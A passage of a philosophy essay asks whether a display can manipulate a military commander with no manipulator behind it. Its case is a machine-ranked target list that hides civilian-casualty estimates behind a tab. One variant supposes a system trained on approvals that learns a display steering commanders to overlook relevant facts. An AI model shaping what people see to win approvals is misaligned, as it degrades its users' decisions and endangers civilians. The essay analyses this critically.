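# Manipulation Without a Manipulator in Algorithmically Framed Decisions

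## A ranked target list and the choice it frames

Manipulation, as most people use the word, is a way of influencing someone that differs from both giving them reasons and forcing them. Familiar examples involve a manipulator, as when Iago works Othello into a jealous rage. But software that presents options has to show them in some order, and usually has to leave some details for a second page. Those arrangements can change what people choose even if nobody meant them to. Philosophers disagree about whether such influence can be manipulation. The disagreement matters wherever software ranks options for people, including when it ranks possible targets for military commanders.

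In a hypothetical case, a commander has one hour to review a machine-ranked list of twelve target nominations, or possible targets awaiting her decision. She can authorise strikes on four. The first screen omits the estimate of how many civilians are likely to be present at each target, which is one click away in a separate tab. All the information in the system is accurate. She reads the first screen and authorises the top four without opening the tab for the second nomination. She would have rejected that nomination if its estimate had been on the first screen.

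The same display could have come about in three ways. In the *tuned list*, an engineer wanted commanders to approve certain targets, including the second nomination, and arranged the display to get that result. He put the civilian estimates behind a tab because he expected them to put commanders off. In the *learned list*, developers trained the system with a reward for every approval, and the training produced this display without anyone arranging it or noticing its effect on users. In the *leftover list*, the tabs came from an old template, and the effect on users played no part in how the display came about or why it stayed.

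The tuned list seems clearly to manipulate her, because there is a schemer behind it. The leftover list looks like the result of poor design and bad luck. The learned list is harder to classify, because it has no schemer but its display is not an accident.

The order, the numbers and the closed tab are the same in each history, and the evidence that would distinguish the histories (the engineer's emails, the training records, the age of the template) is not on her screen. If manipulation depends on history, she could study the screen for the whole hour and still not know whether she was manipulated.

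The details of this case don't come from a real system, but machine-assisted target lists are in use. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes how American forces used software called Maven to identify and prioritise targets in the 2026 war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours.

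### From a nomination to a place on the list

Nomination is one stage in the procedure armed forces use to decide what to strike. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for action. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group of people against which a force can use a capability to produce an effect. In the American procedure, analysts first build a file on a candidate. A board or similar body then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If it passes, subordinate commands and other agencies can nominate it for action in a given period. The staff merges the nominations into a draft list, ranked by priority, for the commander's approval.

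A *target nomination* is a person, object or place that someone or some system has proposed for a possible strike and that still awaits a human decision. A machine can propose and rank targets, but in this case the commander still makes the decision.

Order matters because a draft list may hold more targets than the available forces can engage. In that case, under the doctrine, the staff draws what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "cut line" to mark the targets that forces will most likely engage. The line is an estimate, and events can move a target across it in either direction. The commander with four strikes has a cut line under the fourth entry. If she simply follows the ranking, a nominated target that moves from fifth place to fourth will be attacked, while one that moves from twelfth to eleventh still won't be.

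The order typically comes from a score. Suppose the software rates every nomination between 0 and 1 for military value and for confidence that the identification is correct, then multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. Nomination A has a value of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.6, and nomination B has a value of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9. If value has a weight of 0.7 and confidence a weight of 0.3, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.69, so A ranks above B. Swapping the weights also swaps the scores and puts B above A, even though the information about both targets is unchanged.

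Sorting also discards the distances between scores. The fourth and fifth nominations might differ by a thousandth of a point, but on a plain numbered list they would look as far apart as the first and second. The commander also can't infer anything about civilians from a high rank unless civilian presence went into the score, and the first screen may not show whether it did.

She did not choose the order of the list or the state in which the display opens. A *default* is what a system shows or does unless someone changes it, and here the defaults are a list sorted by score and closed tabs. She could re-sort the list, and an hour is plenty of time to open all twelve tabs, but people usually leave such settings alone, and she does too. What is behind the tabs matters, because under American doctrine trained and certified staff normally estimate a strike's likely collateral damage so that the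 commander knows the level and extent of the risk.

### How framing changes a choice

*Framing* covers the features of a presentation (order, wording, defaults) that can change a choice while the facts stay the same. In the standard example, a surgeon tells a patient either that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% mortality rate. The two statements are equivalent, but patients seem more willing to have the operation when they hear the survival rate.

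The evidence goes back to McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, who asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery was more attractive to all three groups when the description gave the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. The physicians' training did not protect them. These were the figures behind the two descriptions:

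| Of 100 people | Surgery: dead | Surgery: alive | Radiation: dead | Radiation: alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| By one year | 32 | 68 | 23 | 77 |
| By five years | 66 | 34 | 78 | 22 |

*Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% of participants in the original study chose surgery when they read about survivors, and 58% when they read about deaths. The paper's replication with 150 students in Milan found a much wider gap, 81.3% against 20.0%, and students of statistics and medicine were as susceptible to the effect as everyone else.

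The cause is less settled. McNeil and colleagues thought that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. Macchi and Zulato suspected that people misread the death figures. The figures are cumulative, so the 32 people who have died by one year include the 10 who died during treatment, but some of their participants added the numbers up. That gives 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients, against 101 for radiation, and makes surgery look deadlier over five years although it is safer. When Macchi and Zulato rewrote the figures to count only new deaths at each stage (10, then 22, then 34), the framing effect disappeared.

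This explanation cannot account for every framing effect, because a surgeon who quotes a single percentage gives the patient nothing to add up. It does show that the facts on the page can stay the same while readers come to believe different things. True statements can leave someone with a false belief, or they can leave someone with accurate beliefs but a different feeling about them. An account of manipulation may treat these two effects differently.

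Framing differs from removing options and from stating falsehoods, which are cruder ways of getting the same result. The software would have removed options if it had deleted eight nominations from the list, and it would have stated a falsehood if the entry for the second nomination had read "no civilians present". The display in the case does neither. But it comes closer to withholding information than the surgeon does, because a commander who stays on the first screen has less information than one who opens the closed tab, while the surgeon's patient hears the same information whichever sentence the surgeon picks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) allows that even an accurate presentation might manipulate through the choice of what to include, and the closed tab raises that worry.

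Framing can be manipulative even when some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to mention one figure first, every list has a top, and a screen of finite size leaves something off. Some defenders of "nudges" (small changes to how a choice appears, meant to lead people to better decisions) argue along these lines that framing can hardly be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a packed subway train, on his way to a job interview. He cannot help bumping into people, but when he notices a rival for the job, he uses the crush to bump the rival out of the door just as it closes. He is not excused just because some bumping was unavoidable.

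The answer seems right, and it quickly sorts two of the three lists. The engineer behind the tuned list is like the man with the rival, and the leftover list is like ordinary jostling. But nothing in the story corresponds to the learned list, where nobody set out to steer the choice and the display survived training because it brought in approvals.

### Neither persuasion nor coercion

Philosophers usually explain manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons to weigh for themselves. An analyst who tells the commander that the second target will move before dawn is trying to persuade her this way. A superior who threatens to end her career unless she signs is coercing her, because the threat makes refusal so damaging that she has little real choice. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) use the term "demarcation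 problem" for the task of distinguishing manipulation from both. They point out that defining manipulation as "influence that is not coercive" is not enough to solve the problem, partly because coercion and persuasion are themselves not well understood.

According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". By that test, nobody coerces the commander in any of the three histories, because all twelve nominations stay open to her and nobody threatens her.

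It is harder to say whether the list persuades her. A ranking from a reliable system is a kind of reason, since it is sensible for her to give high scores weight if they have gone with good targets in the past. But the tab's position made the difference to her decision, and it gives her no reason to think that the second target is free of civilians.

But plenty of influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is harmless. Someone who dresses well for an interview gives the employer little evidence of what they are usually like, yet it would be odd to accuse them of manipulation. So showing that the display influenced the commander without giving her a reason is not enough, and an account of manipulation has to say what else is required.

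### What the influence does, and where it comes from

Much of the confusion about cases like this one comes from conflating two questions. The first is what effect an influence must have on a person to be manipulative. The second is whether it must come from someone with an intention, or from anyone at all. The display and its effect on the commander are the same in all three histories, so anyone who judges the tuned, learned and leftover lists differently must be relying on something about the source.

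Most writers think the source matters. Jongepier and Klenk report that accounts of manipulation almost always require intention. They repeat an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend but adds that they never meant to and had no idea they were doing it. The apology sounds wrong, and a natural explanation is that people don't manipulate others by accident.

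A weak intention requirement for manipulation is only that the manipulator be an agent who can form intentions. A stronger one is that the manipulator have a particular intention, such as making someone believe or feel something they should not. The engineer behind the tuned list meets both. The developers of the learned list are agents, and they intended to build a system whose nominations commanders would approve, but none of them intended to hide civilian estimates from anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, an algorithm that tries out variations of an interface and keeps those that increase some behaviour, and treats it as an open question whether such an algorithm manipulates its users.

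Three accounts of manipulation's effect apply most directly to a display. On the *trickery account*, manipulating someone means leading them into a faulty belief, emotion, desire or pattern of attention. On the *vulnerability account*, it means steering them by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. On the *bypassing-reason account*, it means influencing them in a way that goes around or subverts their rational deliberation. Other philosophers emphasise pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, which is more typical of a friend or colleague than of a web page the user can close.

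## Manipulation as trickery

People can lead others astray without lying. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) begins with eight examples that all seem to be manipulation, though several involve no deception. The examples include a swindler who poses as a police officer to get at a woman's savings and an adult who sulks until his friend gives in. In another, B. F. Skinner's students, as the story goes, paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway.

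According to Noggle, the manipulator in each of these cases tries to make someone's mental states fall short of the norms that apply to them. A belief ought to be true. A desire ought to match the person's own view of what she has most reason to do, so tempting someone can be manipulative even if she knows what is going on. An emotion ought to suit the situation. In one of Noggle's stories, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness would be appropriate. Few people have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions, so the test is whether someone is trying to move them further from the ideal.

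In this scheme, the two explanations of the framing effect in the lung cancer study involve different faults. In one, patients add up cumulative deaths and form the false belief that surgery is deadlier. In the other, they read the figures correctly but feel the deaths more strongly than they should, which is a faulty emotion. A surgeon who chose the wording to produce either fault would be manipulating them.

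### The norm of attention

A ranked list can steer someone without giving her any false beliefs, because it works mainly by directing her attention. Noggle also has a norm for attention, which is that a person should ideally attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation. So a manipulator can use true statements, either by raising irrelevant facts, as Iago does, or by burying the relevant ones among many others. He can also leave relevant facts out, like a charity that collects donations without mentioning how much goes on salaries and other overheads.

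The closed tab is nearly an omission, although the commander can open it with one click. If the charity printed its overheads on the back of the leaflet because it expected donors not to turn it over, it would still be trying to keep a relevant fact out of their deliberations, even though they could have turned it over.

Taken literally, "if and only if" is too strict for any list. Relevance comes in degrees, and no screen could show every relevant fact about twelve targets and nothing else. Noggle's discussion of emotions suggests a more workable norm, that a fact should stand out to the extent that it is relevant. In his example, Hansel sulks about where to have dinner when it is Gretel's turn to choose. Gretel already knows what he wants, so she learns nothing new from the sulking. Hansel is trying to make his preference weigh more with her than it should.

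A place on a list, like Hansel's sulking, can add weight without adding information. With four strikes to assign, the commander may treat the difference between fourth and fifth place as decisive even if the scores are almost equal. The closed tab reduces the weight of the civilian estimate by making it less prominent than the military value, though both bear on whether to strike.

The commander therefore falls short of the norm in all three histories, whoever arranged the screen.

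### Bad reasons and mistakes

In a similar account from 1995, the philosopher Claudia Mills says that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, and is interested in reasons only as "causal levers" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A high rank on the list is a good reason to favour a target if the score tracks what the commander needs to know. If an engineer chose the weights just to lift the target into second place, the rank is a bad reason that looks like a good one.

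The closed tab is harder to describe in Mills's terms, because hiding a fact is different from offering a bad reason. Noggle makes the related objection that some manipulators work on desires or emotions without offering reasons. Anne Barnhill gives the example of someone selling a house who bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer.

Noggle's later book, *Manipulation* (2025), extends his view to nagging, emotional blackmail and other kinds of pressure. These were a problem for the trickery account because they can work on someone who has no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. Noggle's "Mistake Account" explains them through akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A parent who buys a phone just to stop the nagging, while still thinking it a bad idea, acts akratically. On this account, manipulation works by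 inducing either kind of mistake, a faulty mental state or an akratic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the claim about pressure is still open to doubt.

The Mistake Account allows two descriptions of the commander's mistake. If she thinks she ought to open all twelve tabs but can't be bothered, her choice is akratic. If it never occurs to her that the tab for the second nomination might matter, the fault is in her attention.

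Noggle also holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. But it isn't clear that this explains why people often experience manipulation as a violation, since they make mistakes on their own all the time without feeling that anyone has wronged them.

### Why the account includes an aim

On Noggle's 1996 account, influencing someone for the worse counts as manipulation only if the influencer is trying to do so. Suppose an analyst misreads a map and sincerely tells the commander that a building is a weapons store when it is a bakery. He has given her a false and perhaps disastrous belief, but it would be strange to say that he manipulated her.

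Noggle compares manipulation to lying. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, but a sincere mistake is not a lie. Similarly, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of an ideal, though a person can also fall short without anyone trying to cause it.

The aim also distinguishes manipulation from innocent uses of the same methods. Describing starving children in vivid detail could be an attempt to exploit a listener's sympathy, or an honest attempt to get her to give the children's suffering its proper weight. Conditioning can produce irrational desires, but a therapist can also use it to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs. Noggle concludes that no method is manipulative in itself, and that whether its use is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person. By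 this reasoning, tabs aren't manipulative in themselves, since an engineer might use them just to make a crowded screen readable.

The manipulator's aim also explains the victim's complaint. According to Noggle, rational agents as such try to reason from true and relevant beliefs and to act on the result. A manipulator tries to thwart this, and so treats his victim as less than a person. The commander could make this complaint against an engineer who hid what he knew she ought to see, but not against an old template. She could still reasonably ask why nobody had checked the template.

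Other philosophers think manipulation requires only something weaker than an aim. Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that negligence about whether an influence reveals reasons is enough.

### The sincere engineer

If a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of an ideal, it matters whose ideal it is, because people disagree about which facts are relevant and which emotions are appropriate. Noggle considers an objective ideal, the victim's ideal and the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's. One reason is that lying similarly depends on what the liar believes. Another is that people often can't be sure what is really relevant, or what someone else considers relevant, so under either of the other two ideals they could manipulate without knowing it. Noggle sees little sense in prohibiting an act if people can't tell when they are performing it.

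Suppose the engineer behind the tuned list sincerely believes that his ranking is right. Whether he manipulates the commander still depends on which of two forms this belief takes.

He might believe that the second target should be struck, but accept that a careful commander would look at the civilian estimate before deciding. In that case he is hiding something he considers relevant, so on Noggle's account he manipulates her, however confident he is about the target. Noggle allows that manipulating someone for the sake of a better final state might sometimes be permissible.

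Or he might believe that the estimates don't deserve her attention, perhaps because he thinks they are too unreliable to be useful. Then he is trying to direct her attention to what he considers relevant. Noggle calls this kind of influence counselling. He accepts that this means a racist who sincerely tries to spread racial fear does not act manipulatively, and neither does an advertiser who believes his own advertisement, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. Noggle adds that such people can still be doing wrong, and that the sincere racist might be worse than one who is only pretending.

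The engineer behind the tuned list hid the estimates because he expected them to put commanders off, but the original description doesn't specify whether he thought commanders would be right to hesitate or would be overreacting. So on this version, even the tuned list, which looked like the easy case, is manipulation or not depending on whether he thought the estimates were relevant.

Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein avoid this result by judging the fault objectively. Their test is whether the influence actually leaves someone with a faulty mental state or a bad reason, whatever the influencer thinks. The number of civilians near a target bears on whether to strike it. An engineer who arranges the display so that the commander overlooks that number makes her deliberation worse, so he manipulates her even if he is sincere. She would probably agree once she found out about the tab.

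The objective version has its own problems. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that it implies someone could manipulate a person by moving her towards an attitude that they both sincerely consider ideal, perhaps after serious reflection. There may also be no objective standard for some attitudes, such as how annoyed Peter should be about the picnic. That problem is less serious for the commander's decision, because reasonable people can disagree about how much weight to give to expected civilian deaths but can hardly deny that they deserve some.

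An account that judges the fault objectively still requires some intention. Hanna's formulation refers to "the intentional use of nonrational means of influence". The engineer no longer has to intend the commander to deliberate badly, but he does have to use the display intentionally to influence her.

### Werner's criticism and a reply

Werner mainly objects to the version that judges manipulation by the influencer's ideals. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to make her afraid. The principal thinks she should be afraid, and he may even want to stop her from thinking clearly. On this version, he does not manipulate her, because he is moving her towards what he considers ideal for her.

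A more extreme character, Egon, believes that other people are in their ideal state when they are most useful to him. He can deceive them and play on their emotions without ever trying to lead them away from that state. Werner points out that the more self-centred someone's idea of what is good for others, the less often his behaviour will count as manipulation, though one would expect the opposite.

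Egon is a caricature, but an engineer could end up with a similar outlook without being especially wicked. After years of work on approval rates, he might come to think that a good commander trusts the ranking. By that standard, anything that gets her to approve more nominations improves her judgement.

Werner also describes cases with the opposite problem. Suppose the principal, who thinks the student would be better off uneducated, is helpful and informative to her one day out of professional habit. He has moved her away from what he considers her ideal state, so his kindness seems to count as manipulation.

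This last objection is weaker than the others. Noggle's definition requires an intention to lead someone astray. The principal may notice what he is doing and regret it, but he doesn't help the student in order to lead anyone astray.

The best reply about the principal's cruelty, and about Egon, comes from a later paper by Noggle that Werner discusses. Noggle suggests using the influencer's ideals to judge whether that person is guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective standards to settle questions of policy, such as whether to let doctors use nudges. This works quite well for the target list. An armed force could ban the display because it hides relevant facts, without finding out what the engineer believed. His beliefs would matter if someone wanted to accuse him personally of manipulation.

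Werner objects that the proposal leaves two uses of the word "manipulation" with no systematic link between them, and that it still allows each person to set the standard for his own guilt. He is right that this is uncomfortable, but a sincere engineer who is cleared of manipulation can still be blamed for other things, including carelessness and contempt for the people near the target. Still, it seems wrong to say that Egon never manipulates anyone, which is a reason to prefer the objective version.

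Noggle hopes that people who are trying to avoid manipulating others will examine their own intentions, but Werner argues that Noggle's account also fails to tell them which of their ideals to consult. A conscientious engineer could ask what he would want to see if he were in the commander's position with his own values, but the answer may tell him little about what she needs. He could instead ask what he would want if he also had her values and responsibilities, but then he would no longer be using his own ideals.

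### Barnhill's definition and the commander's self-interest

Barnhill started from Noggle's account and revised it. In an early draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, her definition requires that the manipulator act intentionally, and it refers to the manipulator's own ideals. The definition she published in 2014, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, contains neither requirement. It has three parts:

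- something directly influences a person's beliefs, desires or emotions;
- as a result, she falls short of the ideals for them;
- she does so in a way that is typically not in her self-interest, or is likely not to be in the present context.

The trickery account describes the influence and leaves open whether anyone has to intend it, so it is useful to Pepp and co-authors in their work on manipulation by machines.

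Barnhill added the clause about self-interest to handle cases like that of an adviser who persuades a president to approve torture and an invasion by telling him that looking tough will get him re-elected. The president falls short of several ideals because he is far too selfish, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only informed and advised him, not manipulated him. Manipulation can also serve the person's interests, however. In Barnhill's view, a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine manipulates him, even though the medicine is good for him. So Barnhill asks whether this *way* of falling short is typically in the person's interest. Doing things because someone flirted typically isn't, even if it is in this patient's case.

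The clause fits the commander poorly, because her error harms the civilians near the second target. She may lose nothing, and if her superiors value speed, ignoring the estimate might even help her career. Whether the display manipulates her then depends on how one describes her failure. The definition is satisfied if she decided without relevant information, which is typically bad for the person who does it, but it may not be if she overlooked the deaths of strangers, which often does that person no harm. Both descriptions are accurate, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

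One possible repair is to replace her self-interest with the interests she has a duty to protect. That would cover the civilians, but it would also reverse Barnhill's verdict on the president, who has a duty to protect people too.

A better repair would ask whether the person falls short in a way that typically works against what she is trying to achieve in making the decision, or is likely to do so in the present context. The commander is trying to choose targets that meet her own standard for civilian risk, and the display leads her to approve one that doesn't. The president is trying to win an election, and the adviser helps him do it. The patient is trying to avoid his medicine and the house buyers are trying to find a good house, so the flirting and the smell of cookies still count as manipulation. A possible drawback is that the closed tab wouldn't manipulate a commander who didn't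 care about civilians at all, since it wouldn't work against anything she was trying to achieve. That may be the right result, because her callousness would explain the decision better than the tab would.

### Where the learned list drops out

The developers of the learned list wanted approvals, but the training would have rewarded an approval after an hour's careful reading as much as the commander's hasty one. Their goal didn't require her to overlook anything, and they hadn't noticed that the display made her do so. The training procedure includes no standard for what a commander ought to attend to. Since nobody was trying to lead her away from an ideal, the learned list does not count as manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account. Noggle compares manipulation to lying, and on that comparison the list resembles a false statement made without insincerity.

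Mills's version also excludes the learned list, because nobody offered the commander a reason while knowing it was bad. Hanna's version, which judges the fault objectively, excludes it too. That version would count the sincere engineer as a manipulator because it corrects his opinion about what is relevant, but the learned list involves no such opinion, and nobody intentionally used the tab to influence the commander.

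| Version | Tuned list | Learned list | Leftover list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996) | Manipulates her if the engineer thinks the estimates are relevant | No | No |
| Mills | Manipulates her if the engineer knows he is offering bad reasons | No | No |
| Hanna | Manipulates her even if the engineer is sincere | No | No |
| Barnhill, with the repaired clause | Manipulates her | Manipulates her | Manipulates her |

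Whether the learned list is manipulation under the Mistake Account depends on the version of the account. In Noggle's 2020 version, as Werner describes it, manipulation is an *attempt* to get someone to make a mistake, which would exclude the learned list. The list qualifies if manipulation is just influence that works by inducing a mistake.

Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, defends the trickery account but wants to extend it to "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. That might cover developers who didn't care how their system won approvals, but it wouldn't cover those who did care and failed to notice the tab.

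Barnhill's published definition counts the learned list as manipulation because it doesn't require an aim. But it sets no other condition on how the display came about, so it counts the leftover list too. Anyone who thinks that the learned list manipulates the commander, but that the leftover list is just bad luck, needs a condition on the source of the influence that is weaker than requiring an aim.

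## Manipulation as exploiting a vulnerability

Barnhill's definition lacks a condition on the source of an influence. The vulnerability account, on which manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people decide, might supply one. People's weaknesses often lead them to decide badly without anyone exploiting them, and perhaps that is all that happens with the leftover list. But biologists say that viruses exploit cells even though viruses have no aims, so perhaps a training procedure can exploit a commander.

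The account also requires her to have the weakness. Experiments on rankings, defaults and machine advice provide some evidence on whether she does, although hardly any of the participants were soldiers.

### Playing on a weakness

The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed an early version in 1978. His definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, starts with three ways of attempting to manipulate someone: deceiving them, putting pressure on them, and "playing on a supposed weakness". He then drops pressure as a separate item because he thinks it is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the other person unable to resist. For example, a staff officer who sighs loudly from impatience every time the commander opens a tab is only being rude, but he is trying to manipulate her if he sighs because he thinks she can't bear to annoy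 people.

Rudinow defines an attempt to manipulate, so the weakness only has to be "supposed", meaning that the manipulator believes it exists. An engineer who hides the civilian estimates in a tab because he thinks commanders never open tabs is attempting to manipulate them, even if they all open them. His attempt can succeed only if the weakness is real. The learned list does not meet this definition, because nobody supposed anything about tabs or attempted to use them to manipulate commanders.

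Rudinow's best-known example is a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in with such a request. The man seems to have manipulated both of them, although only the officer has a false belief. Noggle interprets Rudinow's idea as manoeuvring someone into a situation where she has very limited options, which describes the psychiatrist's position well.

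The commander can reject any of the twelve nominations and open any tab, so she is not in the psychiatrist's position. She would be if the software counted every nomination she had not rejected within the hour as approved. The display works because of what she tends to do when she is free to do otherwise, so the useful part of Rudinow's definition for her case is the part about weakness.

### Hidden influence

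Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) wrote a more recent version with software in mind. In *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, they describe manipulators as exploiting people's cognitive or emotional weaknesses to steer them towards the manipulators' own ends. Strictly, though, they require only that the influence be hidden. On their account, exploiting a weakness is a means of imposing a hidden influence, and targeting particular people makes it more effective.

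Susser and colleagues argue for this with two stories about a martini lover. In one, he ought not to drink, and his friends parade the finest martinis in front of him. In the other, he plans to spend the evening drinking, and his friends know that he worries about his weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides to stay sober. Susser and colleagues think that only the friends with the articles manipulate him, even though they improve his decision. The friends with the martinis don't, because he knows what they are doing and can take it into account.

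Rudinow's definition would classify the martinis differently if the friends were counting on his weakness for them. The disagreement is starker in an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which an employee openly tries to get a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation. They argue that if she can't resist, he has coerced her, and if she can, she has simply been moved by bad reasons. But he is clearly playing on her weakness, and most people would probably call that manipulative. This suggests that the weakness matters in its own right, not just because it helps keep an influence hidden.

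This disagreement doesn't affect the commander's case, because she can see the tab but is unaware of its influence on her decision. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if it escapes someone's awareness, or if it makes awareness harder by undermining assumptions that are usually reliable. Their example is the graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Most smokers couldn't explain how the warnings work psychologically, but they rightly assume that health officials want to inform and frighten them, so nothing important is hidden. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking, the influence would be hidden.

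The commander probably assumes that the first screen shows what she most needs for her decision, and in all three histories that assumption is false. But Susser and colleagues also require someone to intend the hidden influence, which rules out both the learned list and the leftover list. They argue that people already expect not to notice many causes of their choices, but don't expect, and shouldn't have to expect, someone to meddle with their decisions on purpose.

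This reason supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. It contrasts intentional meddling with natural or accidental influences, and the learned list fits neither category. The list is displayed as it is because of how that display affects approvals, though nobody intended the effect. A commander might well expect military software to have clumsy tabs without expecting that training has fitted the screen to whatever gets her signature. If manipulation is objectionable because it defeats assumptions that people are entitled to make, it isn't obvious that it requires a meddler.

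Susser and colleagues also offer a looser notion, "manipulative practices", because it is hard to find out what went on in a victim's head. These are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, which for Susser and colleagues still requires intent. A reasonable developer should expect a system trained on approvals to learn some bad ways of getting them, but expecting it to steer people unintentionally would not be enough to make the learned list a manipulative practice.

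### What a process without a mind can do

On these accounts, manipulation involves a weakness, targeting, use of the weakness, and concealment. The weakness belongs to the commander, so she can have it even if the source of the influence has no mind. It is less clear what counts as a weakness. Susser and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities that all people share from those that depend on someone's social position or personal history, and they treat common biases such as framing effects as weaknesses for manipulators to exploit. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, asks why a universal tendency to follow norms should count as a vulnerability if a universal tendency to be sociable does not.

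It helps to judge whether a habit is a weakness one decision at a time. A habit is a weakness if it leads someone away from what she is trying to achieve and she would want to correct it once she saw that. Leaving settings alone is sensible when she is using a new phone, but the same habit is a weakness if it keeps her from opening a tab that shows how many people are likely to die.

Targeting usually involves knowing something about the victim. Susser and colleagues discuss a Facebook strategy document that leaked in 2017. According to the newspaper that obtained it, the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook denied that it offered tools for targeting people in this way. Anyone running such a campaign deliberately has to know or guess when teenagers are vulnerable, but training can achieve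 a similar fit by trial and error. A system rewarded for approvals can end up with a display suited to the people who give them, even if it contains no description of those people. It could even end up with a different first screen for each commander. Susser and colleagues don't treat targeting as essential to manipulation, however, because a hidden influence can be manipulative when it is the same for everyone.

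A process without a mind can't try to keep anything secret, but it can produce an influence that nobody notices. Such an influence may be harder to discover than a secret, because the engineer's emails could reveal his plan, while the developers of the learned list had no plan to reveal.

| Part | Tuned list | Learned list | Leftover list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | She tends to leave tabs closed | Same | Same |
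| Targeting | The engineer had commanders in mind | Training fitted the display to commanders' approvals | None |
| Use | The engineer counted on the weakness | The display lasted because it brought in approvals | None |
| Concealment | The engineer hides his purpose | Nobody has noticed the effect | Nobody has noticed the effect |

One response is that manipulation comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 book by Shlomo Cohen that treats it as a cluster concept, with no single feature that every case must have. The features that count towards it include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency and an intention to influence people as if they were mechanisms. On this view, the learned list would fall somewhere between the other two, which roughly matches intuition. But this doesn't settle how much the missing intention should count,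 which depends partly on whether a process without a mind can exploit a weakness at all.

### Orchids and beer bottles

Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like a female bee or wasp. A male tries to mate with the flower, picks up pollen, and carries it to the next orchid that fools him. The orchid exploits his way of finding a mate, but it has no plan. In earlier generations, males carried more pollen from the orchids that most resembled a female, so those orchids left more descendants.

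Exploiting a weakness as a plan means knowing or guessing that it exists and counting on it to get a result, whereas exploiting it as an adaptation means having a feature that exists because it drew the same response in the past. Either way, a full explanation of the feature has to mention the weakness. The engineer put the estimates behind a tab because he expected commanders to leave it closed, while the learned list has the tab because commanders did leave it closed and approved more nominations as a result.

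Male jewel beetles in Australia have tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass and dimples make them look like enormous females. The beetles have much the same weakness as the bees, and they suffer for it too. But it would be strange to say that the bottle exploits them, because its makers chose the glass for reasons unrelated to beetles. The leftover list is like the bottle, so the vulnerability account can separate it from the learned list if the account accepts exploitation as an adaptation. Barnhill's definition could not separate the two lists.

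One reason to be careful with this result is that "exploit" also has a moral sense, which is to take unfair advantage of someone. An orchid doesn't exploit anything in that sense, so nobody resents it. It would be a mistake to argue that training wronged the commander because it exploited her and exploiting people is wrong, since that argument uses "exploit" in two different senses. She may still have a complaint against the developers, but it has to rest on what they did or failed to do.

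The second is that an adaptation needs a real weakness. The engineer can plan to exploit a weakness that commanders don't have, but an orchid that resembles nothing in particular won't attract insects. The tab must also have made a difference during training. Natural selection sometimes preserves a useless trait because it is inherited along with a useful one, and training might similarly have kept the tab because it came with a clearer map that commanders liked. In that case the tab would be closer to the beer bottle, whatever its effect on this commander. In the case as described, however, the display itself led to the approvals.

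### The evidence on order and defaults

The most direct evidence that order matters comes from experiments that change the order of a list without changing its contents. *In Google We Trust* (Pan et al., 2007) tracked college students' eyes as they used Google and showed some of them the results in reverse order. Those students examined the results more closely, but they still favoured links near the top and were less successful at finding what they wanted.

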